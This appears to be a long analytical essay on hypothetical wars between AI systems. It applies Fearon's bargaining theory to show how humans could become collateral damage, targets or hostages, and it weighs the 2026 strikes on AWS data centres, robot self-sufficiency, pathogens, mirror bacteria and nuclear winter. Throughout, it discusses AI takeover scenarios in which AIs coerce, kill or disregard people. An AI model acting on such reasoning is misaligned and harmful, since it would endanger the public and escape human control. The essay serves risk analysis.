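# Humans and the Biosphere as Collateral Damage and Hostages in Conflict Between AI Systems

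## War between AI systems, and why humans are left out of the calculation

A war between artificial intelligence (AI) systems could kill people and wreck the biosphere they depend on, even if no humans were party to the conflict. AI safety researchers discuss this possibility mostly within larger arguments about AI systems taking power from humans. Nobody has seen such a war, so writers on the subject rely on a theory that political scientists developed for states and on conjecture about systems that do not yet exist.

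An AI party is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that can bargain, threaten and fight for its own aims or those of its principals (the people or organisations it serves). A bystander is anyone harmed by the conflict who is not one of the parties. Harm to bystanders is collateral damage when a party foresees or ignores it but does not seek it.

### Who would be fighting

The least speculative case is AI used by rival states. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, note that dozens of countries have for years defended their ships with fully autonomous anti-missile cannons. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, describes a growing push to put AI into the systems that help commanders make decisions, which risks escalation. In both cases AI is still a tool that people use, but in a scenario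 by Kalra and Boudreaux, reproduced in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), people lose control of the result after an AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and both sides mobilise AI-directed forces. The *Playbook* estimates the cost at about $5.5 trillion, based on figures that include lost trade but not the fighting itself.

Companies could be principals too. In one story in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a robotics company shoots down a foreign state's spy drones, counterattacks without permission and ends up in armed conflict with its own government. Other companies then fight their own governments.

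The systems could also pursue aims their developers never intended. Describing an AI as having aims need not imply that it has an inner life. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, identifies AI systems' preferences by what they reliably do. Their conflicts could also concern more than territory. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), lists computing power, legal settlements and norms for settling space among the things AIs might bargain over, along with diplomacy between national projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human abilities.

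Researchers disagree about whether two AI parties would ever be evenly matched for long. In a comment on the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he thought conflict between powerful AI systems was the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Nate Soares, who wrote the post, replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and attributed the disagreement to their different views on how easily a single AI could gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, there is little bargaining to analyse. The rest of the argument depends on at least two parties being able to hurt each other.

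### The bargaining model

The standard account of why such parties would or would not fight comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever division of the spoils they end up with, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand. A good explanation of a war therefore has to identify what stopped them from agreeing, not just what each side had to gain.

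Take two equally strong AIs contesting 100 units of something, say computing hardware. War would cost each of them 10 units, and the winner takes everything. Each has an even chance, so each expects 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Any split between 40–60 and 60–40 therefore beats war for both. That set of settlements is the bargaining range. (Fearon's own version has $100 at stake and a $20 price for war, which lowers each player's floor to $30.)

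In general, let the stakes run from 0 to 1, let A win with probability *p*, and let war inflict losses of *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> on the two sides. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. The range of deals both would accept is as wide as the sum of their losses, which is 20 units in the example. The more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more room they have for a deal.

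The result requires three assumptions, none very demanding for states: there is some true probability that A would win, the parties do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the stakes can be divided finely enough that some split falls within the range.

### How bargains fail

Fearon's first explanation for war is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Suppose each AI in the example privately puts its own chance of winning at 60%. Each now expects 50 from war, so only an even split gives both at least as much as fighting would. If both are more confident than that, no split satisfies them. They could in principle share what they know and correct their estimates, but a party that wants a better deal will exaggerate its strength, so its rival has no reason to believe it. In Fearon's historical example, the war of 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan,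 while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan struck at once. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies, but could not use it to persuade Russia, which would have had no reason to believe it.

The second explanation is that the parties cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose the two AIs are equally strong today, but A will finish an upgrade next year that raises its chance of winning to 90%, and any settlement pays out only after the upgrade. By then B can expect at most 20 units from a bargain, since A can get 80 by fighting. If B fights today, it can expect 40. A would gladly promise B 45 units to prevent an attack, and if that promise were binding, both would be better off and A's growing power would not lead to war. But nothing holds A to the promise, so B attacks now.

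Fearon's third explanation for war is that some stakes are hard to divide. He found it logically sound but less convincing than the other two. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and nobody proposed that the candidates take turns. But parties can usually compensate the loser, link the dispute to another one, or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further and argued that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Drawing lots, for instance, works only if the loser accepts the result.

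AI parties might escape some of this because they may be able to bind themselves in ways humans cannot, for instance by adopting a decision procedure that the other side can check. But the same ability could let them lock in incompatible demands. In DiGiovanni's model, bargaining can end in conflict even though every commitment is fully credible and the parties have no private information in Fearon's sense, because each AI chooses its commitments while unsure what the other is committing to. If one locks in a demand for 50% and the other a demand for 70%, each falls back on whatever it had planned for incompatible demands, which may be war.

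### Where the human losses go

Suppose the war in this example would also kill a million bystanders, or everyone alive. If neither AI values humans, each still expects 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting, and the bargaining range still runs from 40–60 to 60–40. If *H* is the human loss and *w* is the weight A gives it, A's value for war becomes *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *wH*. When *w* is zero, the size of *H* has no effect on that value.

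Economists call this kind of harm an externality, meaning that it falls on people who have no say in the decision that causes it. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river and harms people downstream. A government can tax the factory or shut it down, but parties at war have no such authority above them, which is the starting assumption of Fearon's model.

This is arithmetic, not a finding about any real system, and it holds only as far as *w* is zero. An AI that served a state would presumably count harm to that state's citizens as a loss, and leave out mainly the people of countries outside the conflict. An AI that valued humans in general would accept a worse split to spare them, and a rival could exploit that.

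Harm to bystanders does not by itself make war more likely, because the two AIs still save the same 20 units by settling. But it does affect how they would fight. If each AI is offered a weapon that reduces its own losses from war from 10 units to 8 by shifting the damage onto bystanders, each will take it. The range of settlements that both prefer to war then shrinks to splits between 42–58 and 58–42. Shifting losses onto others therefore makes fighting a little more attractive, which indirectly affects the odds of war.

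The closest parallel in Fearon's article is an explanation for war that he sets aside, though he thought it very important in practice, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Human leaders, though, usually need their populations for something. Mohseni cites research finding that states which depend little on their citizens' taxes tend to be less accountable to them, and an AI party that needed nothing from people would be the extreme case. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, make the related point that a conflict that is harmful by human standards might not be harmful by the AIs' own. That possibility is worse for humans than a failed bargain between AIs that both want to avoid war, because better diplomacy between the AIs would not address it.

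### Four ways to be harmed

A war between AI systems can harm people as targets, bystanders, owners of something a party wants, or hostages.

A party targets humans when their death or incapacity is itself useful to it. One motive, given in Soares's post, is that humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, so an AI might prefer to remove them. In a war between two AIs, the technicians who keep the enemy's power stations running would be obvious targets.

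An AI can harm people as a by-product without any such motive. If it bombs a data centre that its rival uses in the middle of a city, residents die because they live nearby. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* draws a similar distinction between killing that helps an AI take or keep power and killing that results from industrial expansion.

Christiano's comment also includes the possibility that an AI at war would seize resources humans own because a peer might otherwise win, even if those resources would hardly matter in peacetime. An AI short of electricity might cut off a region's homes and farms to run its own machines. People can also be harmed this way without a war. In 1903 Russia and Japan exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria, where other people lived, and a successful bargain would have settled those people's future without them. Mohseni shows that a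 peaceful agreement can leave the weaker side worse off than if the two sides had never met, and that an AI able to outbid humans for land, energy and materials can reduce what humans have without using violence.

A hostage is someone whose safety depends on the actions of another party who cares about them. For example, one AI might threaten to poison a city's water unless a second AI, built to protect that city, hands over its chips. Here the human loss does enter the calculation, and the first AI has a reason to make the threat only because the second AI cares about the people in the city.

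### Goldstein's war between AI and humanity

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) is the fullest application of Fearon's model to AI, but it considers war between humanity and AI systems rather than between AI systems. The AI systems it considers have conflicting goals, strategic reasoning and roughly human-level power. It deliberately leaves out vastly stronger systems, because bargaining theory no more applies to them than to a person stepping on an ant-hill. As in the example above, if each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys a fifth of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side.

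Goldstein argues that the usual causes of bargaining failure would all be unusually strong. Test scores cannot be converted into odds of victory, AI systems are hard to interpret, and there has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from. Humans may also assume that machines will always obey, and so be certain that they would win. Power would shift fast and perhaps in jumps. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift power. For example, an AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker.

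The most original part of the paper is about keeping a war limited once it has begun. Goldstein models this as a coordination game. Each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If one side fights a total war while the other holds back, the first gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Human enemies have often kept wars limited by observing conspicuous lines, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. These lines work best when they bind both sides equally, since each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. But an AI side may have no civilians of its own to protect, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. One of Goldstein's remedies, taken from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish a "price list"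 that matches each human city to a computing cluster.

One reader of the forum version of *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* objected that it pits a single human party against a single AI party, which seemed unlikely. Goldstein answered that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete with human states. This reply does not address war between AIs, and most other research doesn't either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also models one AGI facing human authorities, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that work on advanced AI and war deals almost entirely with great powers.

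Some of Goldstein's reasons for pessimism weaken when both sides are AIs. Two systems built in similar ways may weigh evidence alike and so agree more readily about who would win, although their strength would still be hard to measure and a sudden upgrade to one would still alarm the other. The larger change is that neither side would count human deaths as a loss if both were indifferent to humans, whereas in Goldstein's war one side is human and can bargain to avoid them.

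Mutual restraint would also protect people less in a war between AIs than in a war between humans. Two AIs would both have chips, data centres and power supplies to protect, so they might well settle on a rule against attacking them, but that rule would protect a city only if it contained those assets.

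## What people need to live and what machines need to run

The more a war would damage the machines that fight it, the more reason two AIs would have to avoid it, even if they gave human deaths no weight. Some wars could damage machines badly, although people often assume machines would fare well because living bodies are fragile, while software has no body and computers do not eat or breathe. The difference between how badly an event harms living things and how badly it harms machines is called unequal vulnerability, and it depends on the event. A virus can kill millions of people without damaging any computers. A strong enough electromagnetic pulse can wreck a power grid and leave people unhurt at first, though they would be in danger once the water supply failed.

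### What people need

A human body works only within a few degrees of 37 °C. Even a healthy person resting in the shade dies within hours if the air is so hot and humid that sweat cannot evaporate. People die within minutes without oxygen, within days without water and usually within a couple of months without food. Clothes and heated buildings let them live in places that would otherwise kill them, but both now depend largely on industry.

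People also take a long time to replace. A pregnancy lasts nine months, and raising and training an adult worker takes about two decades. Nobody can restore a dead person from a copy, so any knowledge that person had not passed on is lost.

Because people share most of their biology, one pathogen can infect almost anyone, though some people would probably resist it and some isolated groups might escape it. A severe pandemic could also kill people it never infected. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how this could happen. Utility workers fall ill or stay at home, and small faults accumulate on the grid until the power stations shut down automatically, with too few staff left to restart them. Water supplies, phones and fuel extraction then fail, which stops deliveries of the parts that crews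 would need to repair the grid.

If the world lost its industry, its few months of stored food would probably run out before anyone could rebuild. Denkenberger and colleagues still think that losing industry is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. Farming at pre-industrial yields, about 1.3 dry tons per hectare a year, could in principle feed everyone. Getting the food to people who live far from the fields would be harder than growing it.

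People also have some advantages over machines. More than eight billion people live across six continents, their bodies heal, and they can reproduce without a factory.

Ecosystems need even less upkeep, since a forest doesn't depend on a power supply or spare parts. But extinction is permanent, and a change in sunlight, temperature or water chemistry that a sealed machine could tolerate may destroy a whole habitat. Hungry people would also damage ecosystems. For a world without industry, Denkenberger and colleagues consider, among other measures, extending farmland into the northern forests by stripping a ring of bark from each tree, letting the tree dry out and burning it.

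### What copying protects

An AI model's abilities lie in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and store the copies on several continents. If a missile destroys a computer running the model, another suitable computer can start a new instance from the same weights. The new instance would have the same trained abilities but lack whatever the old one had recorded since its last backup.

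Computers can also withstand some conditions that people cannot. They do not catch diseases, and they generally tolerate much larger doses of radiation, although radiation can corrupt stored data and wear out transistors. Their owners can bury them or enclose them in metal that blocks an electromagnetic pulse.

An AI system cannot negotiate, launch a drone or repair a cable from stored weights alone. It also needs chips, electricity, cooling and a connection to the outside world. An AI party could therefore lose a war completely while its weights survived on a disk, and it would act again only if someone chose to run them. Being able to run on enough hardware to pursue its aims matters more than whether a copy survives.

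### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The clearest evidence of what war does to data centres comes from the Gulf. Early on 1 March 2026, during the United States' war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Shortly afterwards, a drone strike near a third AWS data centre, in Bahrain, damaged it. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* says this may be the first time anyone had targeted data centres in a war. It adds that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on AWS, but did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

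Data centres have fixed locations that drones can hit, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. The attack on these computers also interrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery for civilians.

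Many AWS customers had relied on "availability zones", separate sites within a region that back each other up. That works for a fire or a local power cut, but the strikes took out two of the UAE's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated standard recovery plans.

At the end of April, AWS expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months and listed 37 services there as disrupted on its status page, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). In mid-September, more than six months after the strikes, AWS announced it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) that the Bahrain region was effectively offline as well. AWS was replacing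 the damaged equipment but gave no completion date. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

Much like those customers' data, an AI's weights would survive if there were a copy on another continent, but not if the only copy was in a building that was hit. Lost computing capacity is harder to replace. A few drones put these sites out of action for more than half a year, even though their owner planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure, and its suppliers elsewhere were unharmed. In a war fought across many regions, an AI party would have fewer undamaged data centres to move to, and spare capacity is already scarce.

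The Gulf strikes are only one case, and they hit commercial buildings not designed for war. AI parties expecting a war might prepare better. The UAE is already considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

### Power, cooling and spare parts

A data centre in a bunker still depends on supplies from outside. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and without cooling they have to shut down within minutes. Backup generators need fuel deliveries to keep running.

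The grid is easy to damage and slow to repair. Denkenberger and colleagues note that custom-built replacements for large transformers can take months or years to arrive. In 2013, snipers disabled 17 transformers at a Californian substation that supplied Silicon Valley. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million.

A nuclear weapon detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that could cut off electricity across part of a continent and, in the worst case, destroy all unshielded electronics. An extreme solar storm could also bring down grids, mainly by damaging transformers connected to long transmission lines. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that protecting the US grid against both would cost about $20 billion, and protecting the world's grids about $100 billion. In these events, machines would fail first and people would die later, as water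 and food ran out. By then, a shielded data centre with its own power supply might be in better condition than the city around it.

Chips wear out even in peacetime. The research group AI Impacts estimates that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. An AI system that lost its chip factories in a conflict could keep fighting with the GPUs it had, but its computing capacity would shrink every year.

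### Would killing everyone doom the AI?

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, compared losing to a powerful AI to everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself. People run the power stations and replace the parts that break. New GPUs come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created, in which a few companies in different parts of the world control each step. Engineers pass on much of the knowledge through apprenticeship without writing it down, and rival firms have struggled to reproduce it. If everyone died, this work would stop, and eventually the AI would stop too. An AI with long-term goals would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive for now.

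AI Impacts argues that even a very intelligent AI could not be confident of doing these jobs itself without trying them first, and would be staking its future on untested skills. If it practised, people would be much more likely to notice, since a chip factory or a power grid is harder to hide than a deceptive aim. It could instead coerce or persuade the people who already have the skills, but it would need a great many of them to cooperate, in many countries.

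The AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts accepts that this is possible but thinks it weakens the original fear as well, because an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources or kill everyone. But some humans kill others and then themselves, so the post does not rule out an AI doing something similar.

One reader complained that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so misses obvious partial solutions. For instance, an AI might switch off most of its chips, keep them as spares and run the rest on solar panels. That could give it years to build what it lacked, if it already had some robots.

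The argument is even weaker for a war between AIs, because it concerns an AI that chooses to kill everyone, and a war could kill everyone without either side choosing to. Each side might want to keep its own technicians alive and still lose them to the other's attacks or to a famine that neither planned.

### Robots in late 2026

The argument depends on machines being unable to do the work, and they still can't do most physical work. Factories were using a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. But most industrial robots stay in one place and repeat a task that people have set up for them. Replacing the people who repair power lines or service mining equipment would take machines that can move around and cope with surprises, so much of the debate concerns humanoid robots.

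A market research firm estimates that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, 432% more than a year earlier (Sellers 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). About 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. Together with the firm's figures for 2025, this implies that roughly 10,000 humanoids went into real-world work over eighteen months.

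Humanoid robots in warehouses and factories do narrow jobs. One called Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, and others loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) reports that Xiaomi's humanoids succeed 98% of the time at fitting nuts and 90% of the time at sorting covers and folding bins. Humans do only slightly better than 98% at fitting nuts, but errors add up over a longer job. If a repair took 50 steps, each with a 98% chance of success and no second attempts, the robot would complete only about 36% of repairs.

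Robot production could rise quickly. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, calculate that the world's current output of precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030. But they assume that ordinary human engineers and workers run the expansion. On their figures, factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. A growing robot industry could therefore depend on human labour for some years.

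### Why self-sufficiency is the turning point

A self-sufficient AI could power, repair and reproduce its own hardware without human labour. An AI that is not yet self-sufficient loses some of the labour it depends on when people die, even if it places no value on them.

In the earlier example, two equally matched AIs each expect 40 from a war over 100 units of computing hardware, after losses of 10. Suppose the war would also kill the people who maintain the hardware, so that it soon breaks down and is worth only 25 units to the winner. Each side then expects 0.5 × 25 − 10 = 2.5, and would accept almost any settlement instead. If both AIs become able to maintain the hardware without people, it is worth 100 again and each side expects 40 from war, even if the war kills everyone. War becomes more attractive because the AIs no longer need people, even though they care about people as much as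 before.

People could be worse off if only one of the two AI systems were self-sufficient. The self-sufficient system would still expect 40 from such a war, while its rival would expect 2.5. It could then disable its rival by killing the rival's workers, with little harm to itself.

Dependence also protects only the people whose work the AI needs. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, around 1% of humanity or less. Those workers need farmers and doctors, so an AI would have reason to protect more people than that, but not necessarily everyone. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also notes that AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still relying on humans for physical work.

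### When it might happen

Cotra considers an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first it would have to maintain its power stations, buildings and chips. To grow, it would also have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch them into chips and build new data centres. Over longer periods it would have to find new materials as old sources ran out, and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Companies would also have to put AI in charge of enough physical equipment before the humans died, because intelligence alone would not be enough.

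At the start of 2026, Cotra thought AI might stop needing humans within five years and was more likely than not to do so within ten. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about that forecast between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years below 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

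They disagree mainly about whether hardware or software limits robots. Lee thinks current robot hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. Lee expects that producing 100 million or more cheap, reliable robots will take 10 to 20 years after someone builds a good prototype. He points to pavement delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still have not.

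Cotra suspects that software is a larger obstacle than hardware, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. She also considers a route that bypasses robots, in which very capable AI systems direct laboratory work to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about unwritten knowledge. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that chipmaking is profitable enough for companies to train AI systems on that know-how before any such disaster, and that a generally capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

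The robot figures for 2026 give each of them some support. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, and shipments have risen rapidly. But most of the robots are not yet doing productive work, and the successful trials covered single tasks in controlled areas. That fits his expectation that specialised machines will do most of a job while people do the rest.

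An AI could come to need far fewer people long before it needs none. In one scenario that Cotra and Lee discuss, people without specialist training wear cameras and earpieces and do physical work under an AI's instructions. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can fully replace people, but that it would still take tens of millions of workers. Cotra considers it plausible that millions of robots could operate with only thousands of humans. An AI party that needed so few people could coerce or recruit all of them, and the rest of humanity would no longer be protected by being needed.

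A later post in Planned Obsolescence separates three levels of automation. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can barely keep an industry going without people, "parity" when losing the machines would slow the work more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, and the production of chips, power and equipment to follow later. For bystanders in a war, adequacy in production is the most important threshold, because an AI that killed everyone at that point could recover, even though its output would fall catastrophically.

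### The same shocks compared

The table compares how five kinds of thing would fare under the same shocks. The Gulf strikes support the entries on data centres and stored copies under attack. Most of the other entries are judgements about events that have not happened on this scale. All entries assume that AI is not yet self-sufficient.

| Shock | People | Ecosystems | Data centres | Stored weights | Robot factories |
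|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe human pandemic | Many deaths, and more if power, water and food deliveries fail | Little direct harm | Undamaged, but may stop for lack of staff or power | Unharmed | Stop for lack of workers and parts |
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Little direct harm; thirst and hunger follow if the grid stays down | Little direct harm; hungry people may clear land | Lose grid power; unshielded chips may fail | Shielded or distant copies survive | Lose power; unshielded controls may fail |
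| Grid failure lasting a year | Stored food lasts only a few months | Little direct harm; hungry people may clear land | Stop when backup fuel runs out, unless they have their own supply | Survive, but few computers can run them | Stop |
| Drone strikes on a few sites | Deaths nearby and lost services | Local damage | Out of action for six months or more in the Gulf | Lost only if every copy was at those sites | A new factory takes 6–9 months at best in China, and usually two years or more in the West |
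| Extreme heat lasting for years | Many deaths where cooling or harvests fail | Some species lost for good | Keep running if they have enough cooling and power | Survive in cool storage | Keep running if workers and equipment stay cool |
| Sudden death of all humans | Extinct | Most survive, apart from damage by abandoned industry | Most stop within days or weeks as power fails | Survive until the disks or tapes decay | Stop |

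## Weapons that would harm living things more than machines

An attacker usually targets what the enemy fights with. In a war between AI systems, that would mean chips, power stations and robots, which some of the weapons people fear most would not damage. A weapon's danger to bystanders therefore depends on how many people it could kill, what it would do to machines, and whether an AI system at war with another would have any reason to use it.

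### Engineered pathogens

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites estimates that influenza killed 1–5% of the world's people in 1918, and that epidemics carried by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly every community on Earth and kill or sterilise almost everyone it infected. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do this by itself.

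An engineered pathogen might be worse than any natural one, but experts disagree widely about the risk. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who study biological risks, judged it extremely unlikely that one would be the main cause of human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. There are no past cases to check either judgement against.

Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen with a death rate of 99.99% would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.9999% of people to leave only about 8,000. The survivors might be too scattered to help each other, though. If one person in 10,000 survived,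 a city of a million would have about 100 survivors and most villages would have none.

A pathogen is an awkward weapon against another AI, even for an attacker indifferent to human life, because it can stop a data centre only by harming the people who staff and supply it. It would take weeks or months to do its damage, while a few drones can disable a data centre in a day. It would also be hard to confine to one side, so an attacker that still needed technicians could lose its own. Several human states have nevertheless built large biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union continued its programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons.

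### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural life uses almost exclusively left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and according to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), evolution could not produce one from existing life.

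In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They worry that immune systems, which evolved to recognise natural bacteria, might fail to stop bacteria whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones. The viruses and microbes that prey on natural bacteria might also fail to stop them. Few existing antibiotics would work, because most depend on the handedness of molecules.

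Animals and plants could have the same weakness as people, and mirror bacteria could spread through soil and water like an invasive species. WHO considers it extremely difficult to develop and deploy treatments for humans in time, and probably impossible to do so for every affected species. Unlike an ordinary human pathogen, a mirror bacterium might substantially change many forests and oceans, and the change could be irreversible.

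No mirror organism exists to study, so any estimate of the deaths would be a guess, and some scientists think the danger is overstated. The biochemist David Perrin told BBC Science Focus, in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea*, that the evidence that mirror cells would evade immune systems is weak, because short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Perrin also argues that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells, and he expects drug-resistant natural pathogens to be a greater threat. Researchers can safely test parts of this disagreement by studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

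There seems to be time to settle it. WHO estimates that the ability to create mirror life is at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. AI systems that speed up biological research could shorten that time. The signatories of the 2024 warning include people who once worked towards mirror life and then decided against it. According to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist, they do not believe anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria.

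Since the warning, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not pay for work aimed at mirror organisms, ECOticias reports. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct, with voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, as a first step towards government action. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails to be in place well before mirror life becomes possible.

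None of this binds a government. In mid-2026, a ban through the Biological Weapons Convention was still only under discussion, as were legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may make and sell. Scientists also disagree about how early to draw the line on research that could lead to a mirror cell. Mirror molecules are promising as medicines and pose little danger by themselves, so a rule strict enough to keep everyone far from a mirror cell could also stop useful research. Some scientists would draw the line at the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that builds a cell's proteins. Others see it as a useful tool that is still a long way from a living cell.

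These restraints work because scientists and funders do not want to endanger life, and an AI party indifferent to life would not have that reason. But it would gain little from such a weapon. Mirror bacteria would not damage its rival's hardware, and nobody could remove them from the environment after a settlement.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons are useful against machines. They can flatten a data centre, a chip factory or a power station, and their electromagnetic pulse can disable equipment far beyond the blast. An AI system could fire them for ordinary military reasons and kill the people nearby.

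Most of the deaths might come later, and far from the fighting. Smoke from burning cities, industrial sites and oilfields could rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, an effect called nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues (2022) modeled how this loss of sunlight would affect crops, fisheries and livestock. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites their estimates that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In their model of the larger war, global calorie production from food falls by about 90% within three or four years. The death tolls depend partly on the assumption that countries would stop trading food, which is a guess about politics.

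They also depend on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. Reisner and colleagues modelled fires that put much less soot into the upper atmosphere, which would make the cooling and famine less severe. Later work on crops starts from the same disputed soot figures. Shi and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a global nuclear war could cut annual maize production by 80%, and that extra ultraviolet light from ozone damage would cut it by a further 7%. Recovery would take 7 to 12 years. Switching to faster-maturing maize would raise production over that period by about 10% compared with not adapting, if farmers could get the seed.

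The darkness and cold that caused the famine would harm machines less than people. Solar panels would produce less power, but a data centre that ran on a reactor or on gas could keep working, and its chips would be easier to cool. Crops have no substitute for sunlight on any useful scale. Two AIs could therefore fight a nuclear war, agree to stop while both still had working hardware, and leave most of humanity to starve over the following years.

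The number of deaths would depend heavily on where the hardware was. A strike on a data centre in a city could set the city on fire and produce far more soot than a strike on one in a desert, where there is little to burn.

ÓhÉigeartaigh considers nuclear war unlikely to cause extinction directly but expects that it would badly weaken humanity's ability to respond to other threats.

### Heating or dimming the planet

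An AI party might also attack the climate that living things depend on. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill both judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low, although ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some extreme possibilities remain open. In one model, carbon dioxide at about three times today's level breaks up the low clouds that shade the oceans, which adds another 8 °C of warming.

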